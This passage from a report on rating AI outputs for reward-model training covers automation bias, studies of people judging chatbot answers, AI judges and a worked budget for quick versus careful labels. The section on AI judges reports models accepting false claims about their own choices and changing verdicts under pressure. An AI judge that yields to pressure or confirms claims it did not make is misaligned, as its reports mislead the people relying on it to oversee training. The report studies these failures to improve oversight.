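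These results are compatible with the Swedish trial, because the experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would. Suppose a reader working alone catches 71% of defects. With AI, the reader catches an assumed 95% of the defects the AI marks and 39% of those it misses. The AI then improves the total as long as it marks more than 57% of defects. But most of the remaining defects are ones the AI missed, and everyone who uses the same AI is likely to miss them too. For a reward model, fewer shared errors can be worse than more random ones.

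According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The readers in Chen's study saw the AI's scores, but their sensitivity still fell.

### Help from AI in judging AI

In an early trial with AI outputs, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones than it did.

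*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had to judge an AI's answers on subjects they did not know. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers told them that the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

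People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting whatever the chatbot said. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This half did better on questions the chatbot got wrong, but was not more accurate overall by a statistically significant margin.

That second result matters more for raters, because their job is to catch wrong answers. Someone who agrees with every answer scores 75% without catching any wrong ones. The result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

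The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia's team paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were again correct 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

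Both experiments used models from 2023, and newer models make different mistakes. Recchia and colleagues cite a wider review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The teams tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, this kind of help may therefore improve final judgments less. Raters might still do better if they recorded their own view before seeing the AI's, as second readers of mammograms do when a centre hides the first reader's decision.

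### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges do not get eye strain or work shifts, so they avoid some of the problems in the radiology evidence earlier in this report. They are also cheap enough to judge every pair several times. But an AI judge that reads only a log will miss any error message the log leaves out, just as a human reading the same log would.

AI judges can be inconsistent too. Wu asked fifteen language models to compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models had first chosen without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

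Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu attributed the choice correctly but pushed the models to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time. People don't normally argue with an AI judge during labelling, so these tests are of little use for estimating how often its first choice is wrong. But they show that a judge's later explanation or confirmation is weak evidence for its choice, as it is with people.

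The larger problem is that one judge's errors repeat. Ten thousand labels from ten thousand people contain many different mistakes, while the same number from one AI judge may contain the same few mistakes again and again. A panel of models helps only if the models err differently. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

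independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

Datasets of AI judgments can also contain ordinary software bugs. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half the examples. People found the bug by looking through the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Replacing raters with AI judges therefore changes the human job from labelling every pair to checking the judge, and the checkers face the same limits of attention and time.

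### Many quick labels or fewer careful ones

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of rating. Is it better to buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones? The answer depends on what kind of error matters, as a worked example shows. It sets aside 100 hours for measurement, spends 900 on labels, and assumes the following:

- A quick comparison takes three minutes. A careful one, with fact-checking, takes 12.
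- In 80% of pairs, a quick reader can see what makes one answer better. Quick raters choose wrongly in 16% of these pairs and careful raters in 10%.
- In the other 20%, the worse answer contains a convincing falsehood. Quick raters prefer it 60% of the time and careful raters 25%.
- Apart from these differences, raters err independently.

Only the 16% figure comes from data. The last plan in the table also uses an AI to flag pairs that need fact-checking. The AI is assumed to flag 80% of the pairs with a hidden falsehood and 25% of the others, at no cost.

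| Plan | Pairs labelled | Wrong labels, visible differences | Wrong labels, hidden falsehoods | Worth in error-free labels, visible | Worth in error-free labels, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick label | 18,000 | 16% | 60% | 6,700 | Favours the falsehood |
| Majority of three quick labels | 6,000 | 7% | 65% | 3,600 | Favours the falsehood |
| Two quick labels, then a careful one if they differ | 5,500 | 5% | 48% | 3,600 | 2 |
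| One careful label | 4,500 | 10% | 25% | 2,300 | 225 |
| Careful label if flagged, quick label if not | 8,700 | 15% | 32% | 3,500 | 225 |

The last two columns multiply the number of pairs by (1 − 2ε)², the earlier rule for close pairs with error rate ε.

When the difference between the two items in a pair is visible, the best plan is to collect one quick label per pair. A label that takes four times as long is worthwhile only if quick raters err more than 25% of the time, because below that rate even a perfect label carries less than four times as much information as a quick one. Majority votes produce more accurate labels, but they take time that raters could spend on new pairs.

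For pairs with a hidden falsehood, only careful reading gives the reward model a clear signal. Quick labels train it to prefer the falsehood, and a majority vote makes this slightly worse. Arbitration barely helps, because both quick raters choose the falsehood in 36% of these pairs, so no careful rater sees them.

Having an AI flag the pairs that need checking yields as much information about hidden falsehoods as reading every pair carefully, and about 50% more about visible differences. It resembles the Swedish trial, in which AI decided which mammograms needed two readers. To limit automation bias, the flag should show only that a pair needs checking, not which answer the AI prefers. The AI must also flag at least 29% of the pairs with a hidden falsehood, or the labels on such pairs would again favour the falsehood.

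The 100 hours of measurement can replace most of the invented numbers. They would cover 600 gold items under quick conditions, half of them with a planted falsehood; 200 more under careful conditions, all with planted falsehoods; and 600 hidden repeats with the answers in swapped positions. That is enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often quick and careful raters each prefer a planted falsehood. The developer should do this measurement first, because if quick raters catch most of the planted falsehoods, one quick label per pair may be the best plan.
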